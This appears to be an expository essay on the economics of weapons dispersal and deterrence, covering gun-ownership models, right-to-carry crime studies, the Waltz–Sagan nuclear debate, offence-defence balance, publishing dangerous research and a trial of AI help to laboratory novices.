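Sekeris and van Ypersele (2020), in *An Economic Analysis of Violent Crime*, find that the effect of looser gun laws depends on how strict the laws already are and on whether guns help victims defend themselves more than they help criminals attack. In their model, investment in violence may first rise and then fall as the laws loosen. If so, studies of gun laws in different places could reach opposite results and all be right.

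An armed crowd has a better chance against a gunman than an armed individual does. In the crowd version of Wodarz and Komarova's model, the gunman shoots at one person at a time while everyone with a gun shoots back. If 30% of people are armed, a ban is still better for crowds of five or ten. For a crowd of 40, a ban is better only if each of the attacker's shots is at least 30 times as likely to kill as a victim's shot, which might well be true of an attacker with an automatic weapon. Otherwise some arming helps, and the best policy can lie between the extremes, because the tenth armed bystander adds much less protection than the first while wider access keeps arming attackers. Wodarz and Komarova would nonetheless base policy on one-on-one attacks, which account for most gun homicides.

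### The overarming model

Wodarz and Komarova compare policies without asking how many people would choose to own a gun. Fu, Herron and Rockmore (2026), in *Bivalent impact of social networks on overarming*, study that choice in a society where anyone may own a gun. They call a society overarmed if more people own guns in equilibrium than would be best for society as a whole.

People in the model sometimes get into confrontations. In the main example, the results for each person are as follows.

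| | Against someone armed | Against someone unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | −1 | +0.6 |
| Unarmed | −0.6 | −0.1 |

In a simple model of gun ownership, two armed people who confront each other risk a shootout. An armed person who confronts an unarmed one gains the 0.6 that the other concedes, and two unarmed people quarrel and lose 0.1 each. Outside confrontations, a gun is worth 0.1 to its owner and costs 0.15. While guns are rare, a buyer gains 0.7 per confrontation, winning 0.6 instead of losing 0.1. As guns spread, shootouts become more common and buying a gun becomes less attractive, until owners and non-owners do equally well.

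Let *v* be the net value of owning a gun outside confrontations (here −0.05) and *k* the rate of confrontation. The costs of a shootout, a concession and an unarmed quarrel are *s*, *e* and *n*. Then:

- The share who own guns in equilibrium is [*v* + *k*(*n* + *e*)] / [*k*(*n* + *s*)].
- The share that is best for society is [*v* + 2*kn*] / [2*k*(*n* + *s*)].

If a formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. With the example's payoffs the results are:

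| Rate of confrontation | Share armed in equilibrium | Best share for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| 1 | 59% | 7% |

People start to arm once the rate of confrontation passes about 0.07, but society gains from having any guns only when the rate is above 0.25. A bigger concession by unarmed people (*e*) widens the gap, because it raises the equilibrium level of gun ownership without changing the level that is best for society.

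In a Dartmouth article, *How Fear and Social Pressure Are ‘Overarming’ the U.S*, Fu says that the work is not an argument against guns and that the best level of ownership is "often greater than zero". In the example, the best level is above zero only because the model assumes that when an armed person confronts an unarmed one, the first gains exactly what the second loses. Such an encounter causes no net loss, while a quarrel between two unarmed people causes a total loss of 0.2, so a few guns reduce the overall loss. In an extension of the model, Fu and colleagues let the armed person gain less than the unarmed person loses, and the best level can then fall to zero. With the payoffs above, it is zero at every rate of confrontation once the gain is less than three quarters of the loss. If people enjoy owning guns for other reasons, such as hunting, the best level can be above zero without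 the assumption that gains equal losses.

The finding that societies have too many guns also depends on the model's assumption that a person who arms always makes things worse for whoever confronts him and never makes confrontations rarer. The model counts deterrence only as part of the private benefit to the owner, so it leaves out the protection that one person's hidden gun gives others. Fu and colleagues therefore show how fear can lead to too many guns if armed people mainly threaten one another, but not that this threat outweighs any deterrence that guns provide.

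The basic model assumes that anyone may meet anyone. Fu and colleagues also ran it on a grid where people deal only with their neighbours and tend to copy those who do better. On the grid, gun owners cluster together. Confrontations have to be more common than in the basic model before people start arming, but when confrontations are frequent, arming spreads further.

Fu and colleagues then ran their model on three real social networks: street gangs in Montreal, a village in Honduras and an American college campus. Arming began at about the same rate of confrontation as on the grid. As confrontations became more common, gun ownership spread gradually in the village network but jumped from almost nobody to almost everybody in the gang and campus networks. The researchers attribute the jump to star-like patterns, in which one well-connected person has ties to several people with few other contacts.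 In networks where some people have many more ties than others, the well-connected were less inclined to own guns, because they lose their advantage once the people around them arm. The simulations used only the pattern of ties from these places, with no data on who owned guns there, so they don't test the model against actual gun ownership.

Fu and colleagues compare their model with gun sales in the United States from 2000 to 2023, including the surge during the COVID-19 pandemic. For this comparison, they let people's sense of threat change over time. It rises when many people own guns and falls when few do, and a greater sense of threat can lead more people to arm. Rockmore told Dartmouth that the feedback between arming and fear appeared in the sales data with "striking accuracy". The paper describes the model more cautiously, as a proof of concept that nobody has validated on behavioural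 data. An earlier version of its supplement, *Supplemental Information for “Bivalent Impact of Social Networks on Overarming”*, adds that the model leaves out events such as the pandemic's social unrest, and that including them could improve the fit in the 2020s.

The fitted values also give little support to the idea that people buy guns because they fear being the only one unarmed. On a scale where the loss from a shootout is 1, the fitted loss from facing an armed person without a gun is only 0.0015 (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.1). The private benefit of owning a gun is 0.83 and the private cost is 0.64. In the fitted model, people buy guns mainly because they value them for their own sake, and everyone values them equally. *The Universal Pursuit of Safety* (2026), a survey of more than 5,400 people in the United States, found that owners and non-owners both want to be safe but disagree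 sharply about whether guns make them safer.

The supplement also estimates whether armed bystanders make a gathering safer, given that each of them may cause an accident. Suppose 100 people meet, 30 of them are armed, and each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being there to attack the others. The formulas imply that the guns do more good than harm only if an armed person makes a dangerous mistake less than about once in 300,000 days of carrying, which is more than 800 years. But the formulas give a massacre the same weight as a single accident. If an attack would kill ten times as many people as a mistake, the break-even rate of mistakes would be ten times as high.

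### Whether such games ever settle

These models assume, or at least allow, that people's choices settle into an equilibrium. Kusnezov and Jones (2017), in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, doubt that this happens with technologies that huge numbers of people can use, such as hacking tools and gene editing. They suggest that games over such technologies may be chaotic and have no Nash equilibrium, in which case traditional treaties and regulations could not make them stable.

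This is wrong as a statement about equilibria. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. Suppose a thief picks one of two streets each night and a police patrol picks one to watch. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because the thief would avoid the patrol and the patrol would follow him. But if each tosses a coin to pick a street, neither can gain by changing strategy. Kusnezov and Jones's own model has finitely many players and strategies, so Nash's theorem applies to it.

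Kusnezov and Jones analyse how players learn. Players in their model repeat whatever has worked before and gradually forget old results. With many players and many strategies, behaviour settles only if the rate of forgetting, divided by how strongly players respond to past success, is greater than roughly the square root of the number of players. For 10,000 players the ratio must be above 100. Since the rate of forgetting cannot exceed 1, players would have to respond so weakly to past success that they chose almost at random. Kusnezov and Jones think that hackers remember what worked and keep doing it, so their behaviour would never settle. Similarly, a thief and a patrol who each respond to last week's results might chase each other from street to street indefinitely, even though there is an equilibrium in which each chooses a street by tossing a coin.

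This is a reasonable worry, but Kusnezov and Jones infer the players' memory and responsiveness from general descriptions of hacking rather than measuring them. The result also comes from games with randomly drawn payoffs, and many real games have more structure. In the example of visible guns, each person is better off armed whatever the neighbour does, so people who learn from experience will end up armed regardless of how many there are.

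Kusnezov and Jones also see a treaty as a way to find an equilibrium that already exists. But a law or treaty with penalties changes the payoffs, as Hobbes's common power does, and can make restraint the best choice for nearly everyone. Regulation can also work when behaviour never settles into an equilibrium. A police patrol that keeps changing streets may keep thefts low even though the police and the thieves never stop adapting to each other.

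If players are as unpredictable as Kusnezov and Jones suggest, that is a problem for dispersal too. A burglar avoids armed residents because he can roughly predict how they will respond. An attacker who cannot predict how thousands of other holders of the technology will respond has less reason to be deterred by them.

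## What firearms and nuclear weapons show

How much armed people deter attackers is an empirical question, but models of arming mostly assume an answer. Firearms provide the most data. Nuclear weapons provide far less, though much of deterrence theory was developed with them in mind.

In 1979 most American states either banned carrying a hidden gun or had "may-issue" laws, under which officials could refuse a permit to someone with no particular need for one. Most states have since adopted right-to-carry laws, which require officials to give a permit to nearly anyone who may legally own a gun. Twenty-nine states have dropped the permit requirement altogether since 2013. These changes let more people carry a gun in public but do little to change who may own one. They test whether armed strangers on the street deter criminals, which is a different question from whether a gun at home protects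 its owner.

### Comparing states before and after

Suppose two states each have 500 violent crimes a year per 100,000 people, and one of them adopts a right-to-carry law. Ten years later, the state with the law has 480 and the other has 440. If both states would otherwise have followed the same path, the law left crime 9% higher than it would have been, even though crime fell after the law was adopted.

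Researchers call this assumption parallel trends, and whether it holds can depend on the years they choose. Suppose a drug epidemic hits only the state without the law, which has 560 violent crimes when a researcher makes the comparison. The law then seems to have reduced crime. If the researcher starts counting at the height of the epidemic and stops when it is over, crime falls in the state without the law, which makes the law look harmful. Crack cocaine distorted American crime figures in this way in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Researchers try to correct for such differences by adjusting for poverty, imprisonment, policing and the make-up of the population, but their choice of which to include can reverse the result.

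*Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (Lott and Mustard, 1997) is the best-known evidence for deterrence. It compared American counties from 1977 to 1992 and concluded that right-to-carry laws reduced violent crime. Lott and Mustard estimated that if the remaining states had adopted such laws in 1992, the country would have had about 1,500 fewer murders, 4,000 fewer rapes, 11,000 fewer robberies and 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults a year. They also found that criminals moved into property crimes that rely on stealth, as one would expect if criminals feared armed victims.

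The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, set up a panel that many hoped would settle the matter. Its report, *Firearms and Violence*, came out at the end of 2004. Fifteen of the sixteen members found that the data up to 2000 could not support any conclusion, because the estimates changed so much with the choice of control variables. The other member, James Q. Wilson, thought there was evidence that murders fell. The panel therefore did not accept that Lott and Mustard had shown that the laws deterred crime, but it did not find that the laws did harm either.

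Donohue, Aneja and Weber added 14 years of data in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (2017; journal version 2019) and used a method that depends less on the choice of controls. For each of 33 states that adopted a right-to-carry law between 1981 and 2007, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states whose crime record closely matched that state's before the law. If a mixture of 60% of one state and 40% of another tracks the adopting state well before the law, the same mixture gives a rough estimate of what would have happened afterwards without the law.

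Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher than in the synthetic controls. The median state's rise was about 12%, or 11% among the 26 states that most closely matched their synthetic controls. The researchers also repeated the calculation with made-up adoption dates to see how large an "effect" chance alone could produce, and the real estimate was too large to dismiss as chance. Murder and property crime rose too, but by amounts that chance could explain. If 10% more prisoners means 1.5% less crime, an average state would have to roughly double its prison population to cancel the rise in violent crime.

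The apparent harm from right-to-carry laws shrinks as a method accounts for more of the differences between states, though it does not disappear in these estimates. Between 1977 and 2014, violent crime fell by 42% in the states that never adopted such laws and by only 4% in those that did. Allowing for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year cuts this gap to 20%. *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime*, a reply by Donohue, Aneja and Weber to their critics Moody and Marvell, gives a 9% rise as the researchers' preferred estimate from ordinary before-and-after comparisons with a fuller set of controls.

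### Why more carrying could mean more crime

The economist David Friedman argued in 1990 that mugging stops being worth the risk even if only a few victims are armed. If one old lady in ten carries a gun, and one in ten of those kills her mugger, then one mugging in a hundred ends with the mugger dead, and few purses are worth that risk. Donohue and colleagues reply that the mugger can hit her over the head first or bring a gun himself.

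Robbery is a good test of this because it mostly happens outside the home, where right-to-carry laws apply. Donohue and colleagues found no sign that robberies fell. They estimated rises of 7% and 9%, neither firmly distinguishable from no change. But the share of robberies committed with a gun rose by 18% on one method and 35% on the other. In a separate survey, two-thirds of people imprisoned for gun offences said that the chance of meeting an armed victim had mattered in their decision to use a gun. Some may have been justifying themselves, but both findings fit the example of the burglar who responds to armed residents by preparing to strike first.

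Carrying also gives thieves more chances to steal guns, because a gun in a parked car is easier to take than one in a locked house. In a 2015 survey of about 4,000 people, those who carried guns outside the home had them stolen at a rate of more than 1% a year. The United States had about 16 million permit holders, and Donohue and colleagues estimate from this that carrying outside the home might supply criminals with 100,000 extra guns a year. This is only a rough figure because the survey was small. The process matters more than the figure, though, because theft moves a weapon from a cooperator to a defector without the cooperator doing anything wrong. In Wodarz and Komarova's model, the share of offenders who stay armed under a ban is fixed. With theft, that share depends on how many other people own guns, so England's share may be low partly because there are few legal guns to steal.

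Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?*, looked for these effects in 217 cities between 1979 and 2019. Right-to-carry laws raised violent crime by about 20% in the 65 cities with more than 250,000 people. The smallest cities in the study had a rise of only 2%, which could be chance. In the large cities, the value of stolen guns rose by 50%, or by about 36% after the researchers adjusted for the value of other stolen property to account for any general rise in theft.

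They also measured clearance rates, the share of violent crimes that the police resolve, by arrest or otherwise. These were 9% lower than they would otherwise have been. Police who deal with stolen guns, accidental shots and permit checks have less time to investigate, and officers who expect to meet armed people may hold back. Arrests for minor offences fell by 17%, which would fit the second explanation, though the evidence for that fall is weak. Relying on armed citizens to deter crime may therefore weaken deterrence by the police.

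The researchers then found that the cities with the largest increases in gun theft and the largest falls in clearance also had the largest increases in violence. Together, these two changes might account for at least 30% of the rise in violent crime. This step is less secure than the others because more violence can itself cause more thefts and leave more cases unsolved. The published version, *Why do right to carry laws increase violence?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2025), calls gun theft a likely cause. It treats the evidence on clearance as more tentative, and estimates that clearance fell by between 9% and 18%.

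Carl Moody and John Lott reject both mechanisms. According to *Crime Prevention Research Center* (2024), a National Rifle Association news item, their updated paper finds that carry laws neither increase gun theft nor make the police less effective. Some observers think the literature is unresolved. Twenty-five years after the first studies, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that so many states had changed their laws that any large effect in either direction should have been obvious.

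That is a fair objection to confident claims about the size of the effect, and it applies equally to the large reductions that Lott and Mustard predicted. None of these studies measures deterrence separately. Fear of armed victims may well keep some criminals at home, while theft, quarrels and better-armed robbers add more crimes than it prevents.

### RAND's review and the view from owners

The research organisation RAND has reviewed this literature for a decade, grading the evidence for each effect of each kind of law. "Inconclusive" means that comparable studies disagree or a single study found only an uncertain effect. "Limited" means that at least one sound study found a significant effect and no equally strong study contradicted it. The next grade is "moderate", and the highest is "supportive". The review's fifth edition, released in January 2026 and the last scheduled, draws on 207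 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026).

The table compares the grades in RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) with those in the new edition, as reported in Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026). Each grade of "limited" or higher is for evidence that right-to-carry laws increase the harm.

| Outcome | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
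| All violent crime | Limited | Supportive |
| All homicides | Inconclusive | Supportive |
| Homicides with guns | Inconclusive | Supportive |
| Assaults | Inconclusive | Moderate |

In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), RAND had already given its top grade to the evidence that right-to-carry laws increase gun violence. The grades describe confidence that an effect exists, not how large it is. Napoletano adds that the new edition finds major gaps in research on defensive gun use, which would provide evidence of the benefits.

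Studies of the newer laws that drop the permit have only begun to appear. In a July 2026 study, which she summarises in *Guns in Public*, Parker compared eleven states that dropped the permit between 2015 and 2019 with states that did not. Violent crime rose by about 7% in the following year and assaults with guns by 12%, while assaults without guns and property crimes did not change. Gun assaults began to rise after the laws passed but before they took effect. Parker thinks gun owners started carrying early, which is plausible, but the early rise could also have another cause. The eleven states are also less urban than the country as a whole, and one year is a short follow-up period.

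Many people want guns even if public carrying is harmful on average. The survey in *The Universal Pursuit of Safety* suggests that owners and non-owners want the same safety but expect different things from a gun. Non-owners expect it to do serious harm, both to the owner and to others. Yet a third of them are interested in getting one, and these are the people who feel least safe from day to day. They would arm themselves out of fear, like the cooperators in Hobbes's world.

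Alsan, Schwartzstein and Stantcheva also gave randomly chosen respondents information about the legal and medical costs of owning a gun, or about non-lethal firearms. Learning about non-lethal firearms made people willing to pay more for one and more willing to lock up their lethal guns, but no more willing to own fewer of them. Locking guns up would address theft and accidents at home, but not theft from people who carry guns. Very few owners would consider giving up a gun, so a policy that relies on persuading them to disarm is unlikely to succeed.

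### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

States hold nuclear weapons, and a small group within each state decides whether to use them, so control is distributed among countries but centralised within each one. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the slow spread of these weapons to more states would make war less likely.

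He starts from how much a government could lose. A government that begins an ordinary war can hope for a quick victory and may lose an army or a province if it is wrong, but if it attacks a nuclear state it may lose its cities. It can avoid this only by destroying all the enemy's warheads first, and it can rarely be sure it has found them all. Suppose a government values conquering a neighbour at 100 and would count the loss of its cities as 100,000. A chance of retaliation above 0.1% is then enough to deter it, whereas the burglar who wanted goods worth 100 and feared a loss of 1,000 needed a chance above 10%.

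A poor country with a small arsenal could therefore deter a rich one, if it hid its weapons or moved them around. Waltz thought that leaders of new nuclear states needed only to want to survive and stay in power, not to be especially wise, and that even brutal and reckless-seeming rulers wanted this. He expected them to be more careful with nuclear weapons than without them, because the danger is so plain.

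### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), objected that military organisations handle nuclear weapons, and that their routines, interests and blind spots keep a state from acting like a single careful person. He argued that stable deterrence requires three things: a state must not attack a rival that is still building its first weapons, both sides must have forces that can survive a first strike, and neither side may use its weapons by accident or without authority. Officers may favour attacking early, before the rival is ready. They may also leave forces vulnerable by parking aircraft close together or following patterns that reveal where missiles are hidden. A rational government would correct such mistakes, but it may not learn of them.

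Sagan had examined accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Extra safeguards can add to the problem. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots who believed that war had begun ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway.

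Other incidents came from both sides of the Cold War, and one from after it.

| Date | What went wrong | Why it stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs | By a government engineer's later account, one switch kept one of the bombs from exploding |
| October 1962 | American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo | By some accounts, an officer named Vasily Arkhipov persuaded the captain not to fire it |
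| November 1979 | A training scenario appeared on American warning screens as a huge Soviet attack | Officers checked satellites and radars, which showed no missiles |
| September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm |
| January 1995 | Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile | They saw within minutes that it was flying away from Russia |

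Waltz could answer that every one of these incidents ended safely, and that people checked the warnings because they knew how much harm a mistake could do. Several independent checks make a disaster much less likely than any single failure suggests. Sagan worries that the checks were sometimes weak and sometimes depended on who was on duty. We can't tell who is right from the safe outcomes alone. If there had been twenty incidents, each with a 3% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 54%.

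### How much the absence of nuclear war proves

The United States attacked Japan with nuclear weapons in 1945, when no other state had them. No state has used them in an attack in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. This fits Waltz's view that a rival's weapons encourage restraint, although a single case during a world war is weak evidence.

The table shows how likely 77 years without nuclear war would be at different levels of annual risk, assuming for simplicity that the risk stays constant.

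| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

The record of years without a nuclear war is good evidence against a yearly risk of 4% or more, but it cannot distinguish well between 0.1% and 1%. Many people would tolerate a 0.1% risk, whereas a 1% risk makes a nuclear war within a century more likely than not. The record may also make the past look safer than it was, because if a nuclear war had destroyed the world, nobody would be left to observe it.

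Evidence about the spread of nuclear weapons is thinner still. Only nine states have them, partly because a treaty discourages others from getting them, so the record comes from a world that restricts these weapons. Nine states form 36 pairs, most of them not hostile, and four more states would raise that number to 78. India and Pakistan are the closest thing to a test among newer nuclear states. They fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, and exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. Waltz's supporters can point out that both conflicts stayed limited, but nuclear weapons did not prevent them and, his critics can argue, may have encouraged one side to think that the other would not dare to escalate.

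### What carries over to other technologies

Four features decide how far the lessons of guns and nuclear weapons apply to something else.

| | Handgun | Nuclear missile |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths one user can cause | Usually a few | Up to millions |
| Time for the victim to respond | Seconds | Up to about half an hour |
| Whether the victim knows who attacked | Often, when they are face to face | Almost always, because radar can trace the launch |
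| Whether the attacker can expect to survive | Usually | Probably not, if the victim retaliates |

Whether average effects are useful for judging a policy depends on how many people each user could kill. A state that eases its gun laws and finds violent crime 14% higher has made a serious mistake, but it can measure the harm and reverse the change. A country that let everyone hold something able to kill a million people could not wait ten years for a synthetic control study to estimate the effect. Even if studies of guns had found that right-to-carry laws reduce crime, they would not show that wider access to a far more lethal technology would be safe.

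The speed of an attack affects both how well a defender can respond and how likely they are to respond by mistake. Petrov had minutes to judge whether the missile warning was false. An attack that unfolds in seconds leaves no time for that judgement, and a defender who fears losing the ability to respond has a reason to automate the response or strike first. A disease that spreads over weeks leaves more time, but a victim who could retaliate may not realise that the outbreak was an attack.

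Waltz's argument depends heavily on the victim knowing who attacked. A government that can release a disease or break into a computer network without being identified need not fear losing its cities in retaliation, however many weapons its victim has. Even with nuclear weapons, the argument is weaker for a bomb smuggled in by ship than for a missile, whose origin is easier to trace.

Waltz also assumes that attackers have something to lose and want to keep it. Most governments have territory and a population that an enemy can threaten. A small group may have neither, and Aum Shinrikyo's leader wanted to bring the apocalypse closer. If a technology gives such a group the destructive power of a state, the record of deterrence between states is weak evidence of how the group will behave.

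The evidence on theft applies more easily to other technologies, because theft requires only that careful people own something that careless or violent people want. How much theft matters depends on what a thief can do with one theft. A stolen gun only moves from one person to another, but someone who copies a computer program or the instructions for making a poison leaves the original in place and can pass on as many copies as he likes.

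## When the same technology helps defenders more than attackers

Deterrence, the threat of retaliation, doesn't work against attackers who have nothing to lose or expect to stay anonymous. People need defences that block these attacks, just as a good lock keeps out a burglar who doesn't care about prison. Nuclear weapons are the opposite case, because no country can reliably stop a large missile attack but several can threaten to retaliate.

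How well defence works depends on the offence-defence balance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) traces the idea to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He measured the balance both by what each side gets for its money and by what a side gains from moving first. Most later writers use only the first measure. By that measure, the balance favours defence if an invader has to spend $3 million to overcome an army that cost $1 million. Jervis argued that where attack is easier, even peaceful states feel threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. This fear is weaker if a defence is useless for attack, as door locks are.

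Easier attack doesn't always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short and small. This last result may not apply to engineered diseases, because a quick attack with one could still be large.

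### When both sides invest more

Dispersal gives a technology to both attackers and defenders, but defenders may benefit more as both sides get more of it. Suppose a country can afford to wall off only half of its border. An invader can walk around the wall, so it gives little protection. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the invader's larger army may achieve less than the smaller one did.

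Garfinkel and Dafoe model this for software and for invasions. In the software model, a system contains a fixed number of unknown flaws, say 10, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders miss. If each side finds *x* flaws, defenders have a (10 − *x*)/10 chance of missing any particular flaw, so attackers can use *x*(10 − *x*)/10 flaws on average.

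In the invasion model, an army could cross the border at any of 10 points, and at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point. Defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread their troops evenly, while attackers concentrate theirs. Attackers lose two units for every defending unit they overcome. The table shows the results when both sides invest equally.

| Investment by each side | Useful flaws attackers hold | Units that break through the border |
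|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, investment helps attackers at first, because they can exploit whatever gaps defenders have left. Later it helps defenders, because they eventually fill all the gaps. This second stage happens only if the number of gaps is limited and the defence works wherever defenders put it.

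Missile defence probably never reaches that stage. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and half of the missiles that get through hit their target. With one interceptor per missile, an attack with 10 missiles lands one hit on average, and an attack with 100 lands ten. Defenders would need something like a solid wall of interceptors to reverse this trend. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could build one, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

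The software model supports dispersal if most searchers are defenders. If defenders search 99 times as much as attackers, attackers never have more than about 0.025 useful flaws on average, a hundredth of the peak in the table. This assumes that defenders repair what they find and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The security researcher Eric Rescorla, however, argued that defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers have found, so more searching on both sides would strongly favour attackers. His conclusion holds in the model when a system has far more flaws than anyone is likely to find. Better search tools could change this by finding more flaws and by leading both sides to the same ones.

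### When one success is enough, and when one failure is

Having many defenders helps if any one of them can protect everybody, but it is a problem if all of them have to succeed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called the first kind of protection a best-shot public good, because its level depends on the largest single contribution, and the second a weakest-link good, because its level depends on the smallest.

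Suppose a program has a dangerous flaw, and each person with a copy has a 1% chance of finding it. Whoever finds it can produce a repair that protects everyone. The chance that *N* people all miss the flaw is 0.99^*N*, and the chance that none of *N* holders misuses a technology is calculated the same way.

Now suppose the flaw is already known, and each holder has a 99% chance of keeping attackers out. If an intruder who gets past one holder can reach everybody's data, the group is safe only if all *N* holders keep attackers out. The chance of that is also 0.99^*N*, but here a small value is bad for the defenders.

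| Holders | Chance that nobody finds the flaw | Chance that everybody holds out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

Increasing the number of holders from 10 to 1,000 makes the group almost certain both to find the flaw and to suffer a break-in, even though the people are equally competent in both cases.

This assumes that everyone tries. Suppose a repair is worth 100 to each holder, and each search costs 0.5 and has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. If nobody else is searching, a search is worth 1 to the searcher, so it is worthwhile. But once 69 people are searching, there is a 50% chance that one of them will find the flaw, and an extra search is no longer worth its cost to the searcher. The flaw then survives half the time, whether there are 1,000 holders or a million. For a group of 1,000 as a whole, it would be worth having about 750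 search.

Hirshleifer found that people underprovide best-shot goods, where the best single effort protects everyone, more severely than ordinary public goods. They underprovide weakest-link goods, where the lowest effort sets everyone's protection, less severely, because someone who neglects a weakest-link defence loses his own protection too and so has less to gain by relying on others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this to computer security. If some defenders find the work easier than others do, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it easy, which helps when one person can protect everyone. It is also more likely to include someone who finds it very hard, and that person sets the level of a weakest-link defence. Having more defenders therefore favours dispersal most when one person can protect everyone and is paid to do it.

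Attackers can also free-ride on one another. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, study a contest in which the attackers win if any one of them succeeds, while the defenders must all hold out. When the attackers value success equally, one makes the effort and the others leave it to him. This limits attacks by people who share a goal, but not by people who each want to commit their own attack.

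### Who benefits from published knowledge

Finding a flaw protects people only if someone can fix it and the fix reaches them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use these conditions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* to work out whether publishing dangerous research helps attackers or defenders more.

Publication does little harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or couldn't use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A paper that explains a principle may help only experts, while working code also helps people with much less skill.

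Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the danger, if it prompts more people to look for a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread. The table applies the last two conditions to Shevlane and Dafoe's examples.

| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | Can it spread cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, within weeks | Yes, often by automatic update |
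| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | No, someone has to change the locks in each building |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes, but there is still no vaccine for HIV | Not easily |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none | No |

The researcher who published a weakness in master keys in 2003 came from computer security, where people usually publish flaws after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. Locksmiths, who customarily kept flaws secret, called him irresponsible. Each custom makes sense in its own field, because a software company can fix a million copies of a program at once, which a locksmith cannot do with locks.

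Knowledge of a defence can also help attackers. Researchers built Grover, an AI model that wrote fake news articles, and a detector for those articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same, which is a reason not to give it to everyone.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more often than publishing software flaws does. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software update cannot change.

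### Getting the protection to people

Many people can look for a flaw in software, and one repair can serve every user, but each copy still needs the repair. If each of 1,000 users has a 99% chance of installing it, about 10 will remain exposed. If their computers are separate, the other 990 are safe. But if they share a network that an attacker can enter through any exposed computer, the group is almost certain to be vulnerable. For a 90% chance that all 1,000 install the repair, each user's chance of failing to install it could be no more than about 1 in 9,500.

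Automatic updates largely solve this by taking the decision away from the holders. Thousands of people search for flaws, but delivery of the repair is centralised in one company, so a faulty or malicious update from that company could reach every computer at once.

Defence is harder in biology. Researchers may design a vaccine quickly, but defenders then have to test, manufacture and administer it, while a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker. The attacker can also choose an agent for which no vaccine exists. This is the main argument that dispersing biological knowledge favours attack.

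An attacker also has to complete every step in a chain, however, and Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme probably failed at the first. Dispersed defence against a contagious disease can also work even when many people ignore it. If each infected person would infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once more than two thirds of people are immune. If cleaner indoor air has already cut that number from three to one and a half, immunity in just over a third is enough. This doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't spread from person to person, because one person's immunity then doesn't protect anyone else.

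### Whether AI gives novices laboratory skills

The balance in biology would get worse if a new technology gave attackers the skill they lack before it gave defenders faster factories. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can explain procedures and suggest why they failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, tested whether such help improves novices' performance in a real laboratory.

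In a trial, 153 novices attempted tasks that represented parts of a process for producing a virus from its genetic code. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, though those with access got slightly further through the intermediate steps.

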